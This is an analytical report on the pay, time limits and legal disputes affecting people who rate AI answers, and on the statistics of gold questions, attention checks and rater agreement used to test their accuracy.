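Many US raters consider their time allowances too short for accurate work. The most detailed figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report based on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which organises workers at Google's parent company, produced it with the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity.

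In the survey, 69% of workers had an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of these workers felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. If everyone answered the question, about 110 workers had an estimated time and at least 56 of them, or 35% of the whole sample, often found it too short.

More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else at least occasionally because of short time limits, and 33% did so frequently every week. Passing a task on may protect quality if the next person has more time. Skipping is riskier if the task goes back into a shared queue, because it may stay there until someone is willing to rush it. The raters least inclined to check answers could then end up with the ones that take longest to check.

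Many workers also spent unpaid time waiting for tasks. Employers expected 85% of them to stay on call when no tasks were available, but only 30% received pay for that time. Two-thirds waited at least three hours a week, and 26% waited more than eight. The median worker reported earning $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Adding eight unpaid hours would reduce the effective rate to $11.76. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who went unpaid for 7.8 of the 22.7 hours they worked each week.

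### How far to trust the survey

The survey's percentages may not apply to raters in general. The researchers tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. Workers with complaints had more reason to respond, although others may have kept quiet for fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement. The sample included writers, content moderators and people who rate search results, as well as people who compare chatbot answers.

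The union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and one of its headline figures sounds worse than the detailed answers. It states in its summary that 87% of workers regularly receive tasks they aren't adequately trained for. But only 46% said this happened several times a week or more, and another 37% said it happened "sometimes", meaning at least once a month.

More importantly, the survey recorded whether workers felt they had enough time, and did not measure their mistakes. Some workers may blame time limits for mistakes that have other causes. One fact-checker in Florida guessed that 75% of poor or unusable work resulted from poor instructions, which employers often revised three or four times in quick succession. Conversely, a rater who believes a fluent false answer may never discover the mistake, and could think five minutes was enough.

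### When the time runs out

The interviews give a clearer idea of what time limits mean in practice. They come from a few people, so they show that these limits exist but not how common they are.

| Worker | Task | Time limit | Consequence of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater at Telus, a vendor | Check whether a YouTube video breaks the rules, even if it lasts three hours | Five minutes | No pay for extra minutes |
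| Former rater on Scale AI's Outlier platform | Tasks on certain projects | One hour, for example | The task expires and the rater earns nothing |
| The same Outlier rater | Find a prompt that makes a model fail | Two hours | No pay unless the model fails in time |
| Fact-checker on Google projects | Check facts all day | Five minutes per task | The employer closely monitors the time taken |

The Telus rule works like the capped hourly pay described earlier. Another Telus worker reported earning $14 an hour, which would fall to $7 an hour if a task allotted five minutes took ten.

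A task that expires creates a different incentive, which is to submit whatever is ready as the deadline approaches, even if the rater has just found a claim that looks wrong. If the limit is an hour, a rater on $30 an hour earns $29.50 for submitting after 59 minutes and nothing after 61. The former Outlier rater also described projects with an average target of five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

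Raters who work slowly may also lose their jobs. One worker for the staffing firm Digitive recalled a manager telling raters on a Google project to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't secured the project yet. According to The Nation (2025), GlobalLogic, a vendor with about 1,400 raters under a Google contract, laid off hundreds of workers early that year. Another Digitive worker linked the time pressure to the layoffs. The threat of dismissal encouraged raters to check their work in the earlier economic example, but here it encourages them to hurry.

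Employers set accuracy targets as well. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described a 97% target, almost no training, and instructions that didn't cover the variety of AI answers. Only 14% of survey respondents found the standards for keeping their jobs completely clear. Raters who can see an on-screen timer but can't tell how their employer measures accuracy may well pay more attention to the timer.

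Reviews may not reward checking either. The former Outlier rater, who had business expertise, said a reviewer without it marked down a response. Appealing took work, so managers advised raters to raise their average by submitting more good items instead.

### Claims in court

Several lawsuits also allege that vendors cut or withheld pay when tasks took too long. Steve McKinney, who worked for Outlier, sued Scale AI in December 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) reports his allegation that the company promised him $25 an hour but paid only a fraction of it. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by the employment law firm King & Siegel, adds that the complaint accused Scale AI of docking pay when tasks exceeded the company's time estimates. The firm advertises its services to workers with similar claims, so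 it is not impartial when it describes such cases as strong.

Scale AI and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the case. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale AI or through two related companies while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), the court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November. Lawyers could receive up to about $4.2 million, which would leave roughly $8.3 million before other costs. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors.

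Chloe Agape, another former Scale AI worker, sued the company in May 2025. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports her claim that the company did not pay employees for work they did on a task after its time limit. The article adds that it was unclear how Scale AI's tracking software worked. The company called such claims inaccurate and said it worked to ensure fair pay. On the day Agape sued, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into whether Scale AI had broken federal wage law. Gazetteer SF links that decision to looser enforcement under the Trump administration, so it is weak evidence that the company had done nothing wrong.

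That same month, Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II sued Surge AI, alleging that near-impossible time limits had led the company to dock workers' pay. Surge AI did not respond to the Los Angeles Times. The law firm Clarkson represented both Cavalier and McKinney, so their similar complaints corroborate each other less than independently prepared ones would.

Infobae reports that plaintiffs in a Texas case accuse Mercor, the vendor that recommends hourly pay to its customers, of deducting hours before paying professionals. They also allege that Mercor set their rates, controlled their hours and monitored their screens. Mercor asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration. The court ruled on the arbitration and dismissal requests on 12 November 2026, but had not published the ruling by 16 November. If the allegation about deducted hours is true, an hourly contract might not pay for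 checking even when it has no formal cap.

Morse (2026), in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, reports a proposed class action accusing another recruiter of treating college students as independent contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods.

These complaints give only the workers' side, and the Scale AI settlement includes no admission that the claims were true. But similar rules come up in the Telus and Outlier interviews, so it is reasonable to believe that some raters have lost pay for exceeding a limit. The lawsuits are about wages and employment status, so even a win for the workers would not show that unpaid time had led them to approve false answers.

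### Instructions to check less

Employers may also tell raters they don't need to check answers thoroughly. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a 2023 Bloomberg investigation into people who graded answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Some had as little as three minutes to respond. In some cases, raters were instructed to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and the guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

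In one example from the training documents, raters had to judge whether Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, was helpful and true. A quick search might confirm the usual dose, but three minutes leaves little time to check whether the answer omitted an important exception. Better pay alone wouldn't solve this, because even conscientious raters would still be instructed to do only a limited check.

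Such an instruction could make sense if Google mainly wanted opinions on style and had someone else check the facts, a division of work that economic theory allows for. But in the lisinopril example, the same rater had to judge both helpfulness and truth, so a single rating could mix a careful judgment of the writing with a hurried one of the facts.

Google later limited when raters could skip answers they weren't qualified to judge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, based on a December 2024 TechCrunch report, quotes the old and new guidelines for people rating Gemini, Bard's successor. GlobalLogic's raters had been instructed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or maths. Under the new guidelines, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note their lack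 of expertise. They could still skip prompts that were missing a lot of information, or harmful content that required a special consent form.

One contractor asked whether the point of skipping tasks was to give them to someone better. A rater's note that they lack expertise helps only if someone reads it or gives the rating less weight. If the company keeps only the score, a generalist's view of how clearly a medical answer reads could count as much as a doctor's view of whether it is right.

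A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood and could give useful feedback on things like formatting. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a test it had released that week, which measures whether answers are accurate according to material supplied with the question. The test wouldn't detect an invented fact in an answer to a question that came with no source.

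### Google's claim about how it uses ratings

Google also told Engadget that its raters' work did not "directly impact our algorithms". It said the ratings, in aggregate, helped it measure how well its systems were working, and that raters also gave feedback on style and format. If this is accurate, these ratings don't feed into a reward model as described at the start, and a rater who approves a false answer doesn't directly train Gemini to repeat it.

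The approval could still influence Gemini indirectly. If developers compare two versions of a chatbot by their average ratings, raters who prefer fluent but false answers could make the less accurate version look better. Wen and colleagues' experiment also suggested this risk.

Google's statement covered raters who did many kinds of work on many products, and Google didn't explain what "directly" meant. The company was also defending itself against criticism, so its statement deserves the same caution as the union's survey. Still, the statement is a good reason not to assume that every rating goes into training. Some workers in the union's survey do RLHF, while others test finished systems or compare search results, and the same mistake has different effects in each job.

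### Professionals under the same pressure

Professionals face these pressures too, despite higher pay. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who worked for platforms that hire experts. According to Infobae's summary of his findings, almost all described increasing demands, less time per task and falling pay. A designer who labelled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

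Some professionals earn good money from the work. In an extract published by Longreads, Dzieza mentions a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. He says earning well depends on speed, luck, the right expertise and each platform's mysterious measures of productivity. People who earn that much may have more to lose by being slow, especially if they can't find similar pay elsewhere.

The contractor mentioned earlier whose client withheld pay for overruns was a freelance communications expert Bianet calls Victoria. At about the same time, the project's workforce tripled. Others claimed new tasks within seconds, and her hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. When raters share a queue like this, one who spends ten minutes checking an answer may find no work left afterwards.

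Outlier also offered bonuses for volume, according to Thomas Le Bonniec, who spent two years studying the platform for the Paris research group DiPLab. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that workers told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows just over seven minutes per task for someone who works without a break, and less than five for someone who takes eight hours off.

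The bonus adds 50 cents to $1 per task, but a rater who finishes 199 tasks gets none of it. This creates strong pressure to rush near the end, much as an expiring task does, and resembles the volume bonus that increased defects in the Fujian factories. But Outlier offers many kinds of work, and 200 very short tasks might leave enough time for care. Le Bonniec's figures come from interviews, and nobody has compared error rates with and without the bonus.

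Professionals also have little protection if a platform disputes their work. Julián Posada, a Yale researcher whose essay Infobae describes, found that Outlier's terms allow it to delay or suspend payment during an investigation and to close an account immediately for any reason. He found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, Scale AI's older platform for lower-paid work. Written terms are firmer evidence than workers' recollections, but they don't show how often the company uses these powers.

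### What employers' own records could reveal

Some employers may already have the data to find out whether time limits reduce checking. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb complained to regulators in four European countries that Outlier used up to 19 trackers, which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file was enough to reconstruct a work session as a video. Such a video would show whether a rater opened a source, ran the code or only read the answer and clicked.

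Scale AI rejected the complaints, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company said that it disclosed its practices to workers and obtained their consent, that only certain projects used the tool that records time and screen activity, and that workers switched the tool on themselves. It also said that contributors know their pay rate before they accept a task. But a rater who knows the rate may not know how long the answer will take to check until after starting.

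An employer could compare recordings of raters' work from before and after it shortened the time allowed for a task, then have experts check a sample of the ratings. This would come close to directly testing how pay affects checking, which the experiments on pay schemes did not do. It would also require detailed surveillance, which noyb wants regulators to stop where it breaks the law. Recording only the total time and the sources opened would be less intrusive and would still distinguish most skimming from checking.

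Recordings could also show whether raters ask a chatbot to do the rating for them. Raters short of time have a reason to do this, since a chatbot can compare two long answers in seconds. The employer would then pay for a human judgement but receive an AI label, and raters who used the same chatbot would tend to make the same mistakes. A rater might also use a chatbot to find a source and then read the source themselves, which could make it possible to check an answer in the short time allowed. Employers therefore need to know what raters used AI for.

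AI tools can also create more checking. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects for the consulting firm Accenture, estimated that after writers began using such tools, they spent a quarter of their day answering complaints about quality errors. The client wanted proof that its tool had introduced the errors, so the writers had to search through old versions of the text. Her estimate is about writers, but a rater who relies on an AI summary of the evidence could also have to check the summary as well as the answer.

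### What developers disclose about pay and time

Public information about raters' pay and time limits is incomplete. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that technology companies reveal little about the data workers behind their models, and confidentiality agreements prevent many workers from supplying the missing information. Chains of vendors and subcontractors make the terms of work harder to trace. The Nation found that raters at GlobalLogic who were hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues, so pay can vary even within a single project.

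Some researchers give much more detail. Hosking and colleagues published enough about pay for readers to estimate how long a typical worker spent on each item, and Wen and colleagues reported both pay and time limits. These were small academic studies focused on human judgement, and they don't show how often commercial developers disclose the same facts.

In addition to the hourly wage, a reader would need to know the usual time spent on each kind of item, the rule for overruns, the instructions on checking and the consequences of working slowly to judge whether raters had time to check answers. The spread of times matters as well as the average. A rater who spends two minutes on each of nine easy items and twelve minutes on one hard item averages three minutes per item. If the employer made three minutes the limit, the rater would not have time to finish checking the hard item.

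## Tests of gold questions

Gold questions are questions whose answers the employer already knows. Employers treat a rater's score on them as a sign of how well that rater does the rest of the work. Most research on the method comes from older labelling jobs, such as judging search results.

### Writing, mixing and scoring the questions

The employer first needs an answer key. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that preparing one takes a lot of lead time, because the questions have to be numerous and varied enough to represent the real data. It recommends the method mainly for objective work with strict rules. Gold questions can test facts, such as the date the Suez Canal opened, but not personal opinions. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers told 3,603 annotators to choose between chatbot answers purely by personal opinion,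 so no honest choice could be wrong.

Researchers use two main kinds of test. One is an ordinary item with a known answer. *SemStyle* (2018) used such items with workers judging image captions, and *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) used them with workers judging arguments. The other is an instructed attention check, an item with an instruction to pick a particular label, which tests only whether the rater read it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put these checks among posts about well-being, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) put them among TikTok comments.

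| Study | Kind of test | How many | Rule for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SemStyle* | Known answer | Some in every task | At least 70% correct |
| *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* | Known answer | At least one in five judgements | An alert after each mistake, and removal for too many (for example, over 20%) |
| *Whose Assessment of Distress?* | Instructed | Three in each set of 30 posts | Exclusion after two failures in a set |
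| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Instructed | About 10 per 100 items in the entry test, 3 per 100 in the main round | At least 80% correct in the entry test |

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels. A rater who labels 1,000 items would see about 32 gold questions. If one in five items were gold, the rater would see 200, and the employer would pay for 200 judgements it didn't need.

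Scoring raters by the percentage they get right is simple, but it can rank someone who gives every item the same label above an honest worker. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, gives the example of workers sorting websites, of which 85% suit a general audience and 15% are pornographic. Someone who marks every site as suitable is wrong 15% of the time, while an honest worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time. Ipeirotis suggests scoring workers by how much their labels reveal about the true ones. By that measure, someone who always gives the same label has no value, but a strict and consistent worker can still be useful because the employer can correct for the strictness.

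Employers can use a worker's score on gold questions to decide on removal, a bonus or the rate of pay. Ipeirotis objects to a single pass mark because good workers have no reason to exceed it and useful ones just below it lose their jobs. The alternative is to pay weaker workers less, based on how many of them the employer would need to reach the required quality. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes another scheme that lets workers skip questions. Each correct gold answer multiplies their pay and each skipped one reduces it. This gives raters who can't settle a question an alternative to guessing. By contrast, the payments in Wen and colleagues' coding task rewarded raters for claiming to be certain.

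An employer can also penalize careless workers with delays instead of docking their pay. Ipeirotis followed bad answers with delays, such as an image that wouldn't load. Most of the workers who had been submitting junk soon left, but 15% began to do good work. The talk gives no sample size, so this is only weak evidence that wasted time can deter skimming.

### How the mix of questions trains raters

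Gold questions can also teach raters which answer to expect. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, with workers who judged whether products matched a shopper's search. A case for an iPhone, for example, didn't match a search for "iphone". Workers had to get through 20 training questions before earning anything, and then saw five more gold questions for every 20 ordinary items. After each mistake, they received the right answer and the reason for it. The system warned workers whose accuracy was low, then blocked them if they didn't improve.

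"Not matching" was the right answer to 83% of the ordinary items. The researchers randomly divided 255 workers among five versions of the job, in which "not matching" was the right answer to between 8% and 84% of the gold questions. As that share rose, workers' average accuracy on ordinary items rose from 69% to 79%. A worker who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 83% on those items, higher than the average in any version.

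Majority votes, by contrast, were most accurate, at 87.7%, when 47% of the gold answers were "not matching". Their accuracy fell to 85% when the gold questions had almost the same mix as the real data. Le and colleagues think workers notice which answer is common and begin to expect it. This helps each worker guess, but leads many of them to miss the same exceptions.

The evidence is limited. Only 116 workers passed the training, between 17 and 37 in each version, and Le and colleagues report no significance tests. The shares of other answers changed too, and some workers may have remembered earlier runs of the job in which about 80% of products matched. Still, the experiment suggests that if the fuller answer is the right choice on nearly every gold question, raters of AI answers may learn to choose the fuller one.

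### Why raters aim for the pass mark

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyses a scheme in which the employer estimates how careful a rater is from their answers to `n` gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark.

If raters were equally careful whatever the test, adding questions would very quickly eliminate the risk that a good rater fails through bad luck. But because luck matters less in a longer test, raters can be confident of passing with a smaller margin above the pass mark, so they put in less effort.

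The simplest case treats each gold question as giving a score that varies around the rater's level of care, `θ`, with a standard deviation of 1. If the pass mark is `τ` and the bonus is `W`, each small increase in care adds to the expected bonus at the rate:

`W × √(n / 2π) × e^(−n(θ − τ)² / 2)`

Extra care benefits a rater most at the pass mark and hardly at all far above it. The rater takes more care until the benefit no longer justifies the effort. The figures below apply the formula to a bonus worth about 2.5 times the effort of one more unit of care.

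| Gold questions | Margin the rater leaves above the pass mark | Chance of failing | Chance of failing if the rater had kept the first margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

In general, the chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to `1/√(n log n)`, the same slow rate that applies to pass/fail bonuses for consistency. An employer should therefore set the pass mark at the level of care it wants, because it can't count on raters to exceed a low one. According to the paper, pass/fail bonuses do have the advantage of holding care close to a known standard, while a payment for each correct answer gives the employer less control.

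Real raters don't solve this equation, and many won't know the pass mark or the number of gold questions. In the typo trials by Ho and colleagues, workers who were unsure of the total they had to reach seemed to aim higher. Raters on a long project have more chance to learn how little effort is enough. The model also relies on the assumption that raters take the same care on gold questions as on everything else. If skimming is enough to pass, raters who do only enough to pass won't check the answers at all.

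### Choosing questions with a reward model

The theory leads to two criteria for a good gold question. First, its answer should be certain. The paper's example of a question that fails this test asks raters to choose between two similar accounts of the history of the bed. Careful people could prefer either, so a rater's choice can't be used to judge effort. Second, the question should resemble the ordinary work in format and content, because raters who can spot the tests could be careful only on those. The paper recommends using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

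Finding that many by hand is slow, so the researchers let a reward model search for them. If the model gives one answer a probability `P` of being preferred, its certainty is:

`certainty = 2 × |P − 1/2|`

An even split scores 0 and a 99% preference scores 0.98. The employer takes the comparisons with the highest scores, and experts can then remove any that look unsuitable. The researchers tried this with a public reward model on six datasets. In most datasets, the model's choice matched the existing label more than 90% of the time among the highest-scoring tenth of comparisons. This shows that the model can find comparisons on which people agree, but not that the answer they prefer is true.

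### Realistic questions against instructed ones

The researchers then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers to a question such as how to smuggle weapons through customs. Two of the nine were gold questions. Each person earned £1, plus another 50p if they got both gold questions right.

Half the participants saw two realistic gold questions, on which the reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other half saw the same questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. The researchers then checked whether people who passed were more accurate on the other seven comparisons than people who failed.

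| Kind of gold question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The gap between better and worse raters was 4.1 points wider on realistic questions, as the theory predicts. But that difference amounts to less than a third of one comparison per person, and the paper reports no significance test.

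Another flaw was that the researchers picked the required answers to the instructed questions at random, so an answer could contradict the main task. In one question, the added sentence told people to select advice on hurting a former partner through social media, although the general instructions were to choose the safer answer. Someone who judged safety carefully but overlooked the added sentence would have failed, which may have narrowed the gap.

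Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether gold questions made people more careful. At most, it shows that gold questions help to identify people who already do well. The seven ordinary comparisons were also clear-cut, because the researchers kept only those where a reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 90%. Participants didn't have to check any facts. For example, one prompt asked for a businessman's home address, and participants only had to decide which reply was safer, not whether the address was real.

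### What easy questions catch

Easy gold questions are good at catching people who click at random. Someone guessing between two answers has a 25% chance of getting two out of two questions right, but less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten out of ten. Easy questions can also expose raters who have misread the instructions, such as someone who thinks an iPhone case matches a search for an iPhone. They also catch people who always choose the answer on the left, if the correct answer appears equally often on each side.

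Instructed attention checks are less informative. One annotator for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* passed them but hardly agreed with other annotators on one of the two questions (0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) finds only modest correlations between people's results on four attention checks in one survey. Inattentive people sometimes pass by luck, and attentive people sometimes fail because they misread a check or click the wrong option.

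In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) found that only 24% of 124 paid workers passed two easy checks. The workers looked for errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels and had the source text for each one. Each worker judged eight ordinary examples and two with an obvious planted error, such as views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. They earned £8 an hour, plus another £4.60 an hour if they passed both checks.

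Some workers may have failed because the task was difficult rather than because they were lazy. They had to mark the exact words that were wrong, and they often marked words that were right. When the company's experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages, they found no error in 32. The problem was worse with longer source texts, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in the source. In an earlier study of similar hotel descriptions, workers only had to say what kind of error was present, if any, and about two-thirds passed a single check.

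A gold set needs both planted errors and accurate answers that look doubtful. If it had only planted errors, a worker who marked everything as wrong would catch them all.

Two of the AI models that Schmidtová and colleagues tested passed the checks that most workers failed. A rater who pastes the work into a chatbot could therefore pass easy gold questions without reading anything. To discourage this, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* banned AI use, blocked browser-based AI agents and flagged participants who copied text from the screen.

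### Questions built around a fluent falsehood

Raters who read attentively but don't check the facts are harder to catch. For example, workers in a study by Hosking and colleagues passed easy attention checks but missed most factual errors in assertive answers.

Choosing questions by a reward model's certainty doesn't solve this problem. A reward model is trained on raters' choices, so the comparisons it scores with the most certainty are probably the ones raters also find easy. If those raters favoured fluent falsehoods, the model may assign high certainty to the wrong answer. An expert who filters the questions would catch such a mistake only by checking the facts.

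The alternative is to build questions around a well-written false answer, such as the paragraph that dates the Suez Canal's opening to 1859. The accuracy figures below are assumptions.

| Test | Accuracy per question, checker and skimmer | Pass mark | Checkers who pass | Skimmers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easy questions | 98% and 95% | All ten | 82% | 60% |
| Ten easy questions | 98% and 95% | Eight of ten | Over 99% | 99% |
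| Five fluent falsehoods | 85% and 30% | Three of five | 97% | 16% |

Requiring a perfect score on easy questions fails almost a fifth of the checkers and still passes most skimmers, while an 80% pass mark lets nearly everyone through. Five hard questions separate checkers from skimmers much better, even though checkers make more mistakes on them. An employer would need nearly 300 easy questions to separate the two groups equally well.

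Hard gold questions also make penalties more effective. In the earlier break-even example, checking an item cost a rater $7.50 in lost earnings. If 5% of items are gold questions, the penalty for each wrong answer must be $5,000 for checking to break even when the gold questions are easy, but about $273 when they are hard.

None of the experiments described here used gold questions of this kind with raters of AI answers, so the 30% figure needs testing. Skimmers who know the subject would do better than that. The hotel study suggests that careless workers might score below 95% on the easy questions, which would make those questions more useful than they look in the table.

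If the fuller, more fluent answer were false in every question, a rater who noticed the pattern could pass by always choosing the plainer one. Le and colleagues' results suggest that raters notice such patterns, especially if they learn the right answer after each mistake. The employer could instead use six questions, with the fuller answer false in three and true in three. A rater who always chose the fuller answer, or always the plainer one, would then score three out of six.

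### The cost of hard questions

Experts have to write these questions and verify both answers. If an expert earning $100 an hour spends half an hour on each question, 32 questions cost $1,600, or $16 per rater if 100 raters answer them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that workers come to recognise questions from a small pool, so employers have to keep replacing the questions. If only ten raters can see each question, the cost rises to $160 per rater. A rater earning $2.50 per comparison would receive $2,500 for 1,000 comparisons, so the questions would add about 6% to that. A small research project might struggle to afford this, but a company spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on ratings could probably afford it.

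Employers could also pay people to look for suitable falsehoods. Ipeirotis describes a scheme called Beat the Machine, which rewarded people for finding web pages that an automatic classifier would label wrongly but another person would label correctly. The largest rewards were for confident mistakes that the classifier's developers hadn't expected. The classifier's error rate on these pages was 10 to 100 times its normal rate. A vendor could offer similar rewards for false answers that a reward model scores highly, though an expert would have to confirm that they were false.

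A wrong or disputed answer key penalizes the raters the employer most wants to keep. Ipeirotis recalls workers who angrily insisted that their rejected answers were correct. The system used for *SemStyle* let workers challenge the answer key, and some challenges succeeded. The researchers also revised or removed questions that workers consistently got wrong, and added new ones on which three annotators had agreed.

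Both practices make sense for image captions, because people can see what the picture shows, but they could ruin a test of fact-checking. If most raters skim, a good question about a fluent falsehood looks faulty because nearly everyone gets it wrong. Adding questions by agreement could also put false answers into the answer key. If each skimmer picks the fluent falsehood 70% of the time, three skimmers will all pick it about a third of the time.

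One such mistake can cause the test to pass a larger share of skimmers than checkers. Suppose raters need a perfect score on ten easy questions, but one is really a fluent falsehood with the false answer marked as correct. Only 13% of checkers would then pass, compared with 44% of skimmers. The employer therefore needs someone to look up the answer before removing a question that many raters fail.

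## Tests of double-labelling and agreement

Unlike gold questions, double-labelling doesn't require the employer to know the right answer in advance. The employer gives the same item to two or more raters and compares their labels, on the theory that raters who independently reach the same verdict are probably right. This works if raters make different mistakes, but if they all skim and believe the same fluent falsehood, they will agree on a wrong label.

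### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can look impressive when nearly every item deserves the same label. Suppose two raters each judge 100 AI answers, accepting 90 as accurate and rejecting 10. They both accept the same 84 and both reject the same 4, so they agree on 88%. But two people who each accepted 90 answers at random would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

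`κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33`

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For rating scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply what they remember about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time but had a kappa of zero. Agreement on the common label doesn't show that people agree on the exceptions, and when raters check facts, the exceptions may be the false answers.

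Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two annotators who always choose the wrong label in a two-label task get a perfect score. Kappa can also be too low, because accurate annotators may score close to zero if 95% of items belong in one category.

### Combining labels without an answer key

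An employer with three labels for an item can take a majority vote, which counts every rater equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed it for patients' medical records. In rating, it would work like this:

1. Guess the right label for each item, for example by majority vote.
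2. Treat those guesses as true, and work out how often each rater gives each label to each kind of item.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

The method's label can differ from the one most raters chose. In an example adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of answers contain an error, and three raters judge the same answer.

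| Rater | Flags answers that contain an error | Flags answers that don't | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Error |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Error |
| Third | 90% | 20% | No error |

The weight for "error" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the weight for "no error" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The chance of an error is therefore only 11%, although two of the three raters reported one, because those two often raise false alarms and the third seldom misses a real error.

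*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators have different error patterns. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it in a simulation with three labels per item, drawn from a pool of 12 annotators that included two who were usually wrong. The method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. In a version without those two annotators, its advantage was only about three percentage points.

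Both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method rely on raters making mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that Dawid and Skene's method assumes that once you know the true label, one rater's response tells you nothing more about another's. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) adds that this holds only if errors come from slips or inattention rather than from biases related to the text, and suggests that clear rules make this more likely. But rules about how to judge an answer don't give a rater who skims the facts needed to check it, such as when the Suez Canal opened.

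### When the same answer fools most raters

Suppose a false answer has the same chance of fooling each rater, and the raters don't confer.

| Chance that one rater accepts the false answer | Two raters give the same verdict | Both accept it | A majority of three accepts it | A majority of five accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.25% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 58% | 9% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
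| 65% | 54.5% | 42% | 72% | 76% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 90% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A majority vote helps when each rater has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer. When that chance is 65%, a majority of three accepts the answer more often than a single rater does, and a majority of five accepts it more often still. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters accepted about 65% of the wrong answers from one trained model.

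An average can hide this problem. Suppose raters accept 30% of 300 false answers on average. If every answer had the same 30% chance of fooling a rater, a majority of three would accept about 65, compared with 90 for a single rater. But suppose 200 are clumsy, each with a 10% chance of fooling a rater, and 100 are fluent, each with a 70% chance. A single rater would still accept 90, but a majority of three would accept 84, of which 78 are fluent. A very large panel deciding by majority would reject all the clumsy answers and accept all 100 fluent ones.

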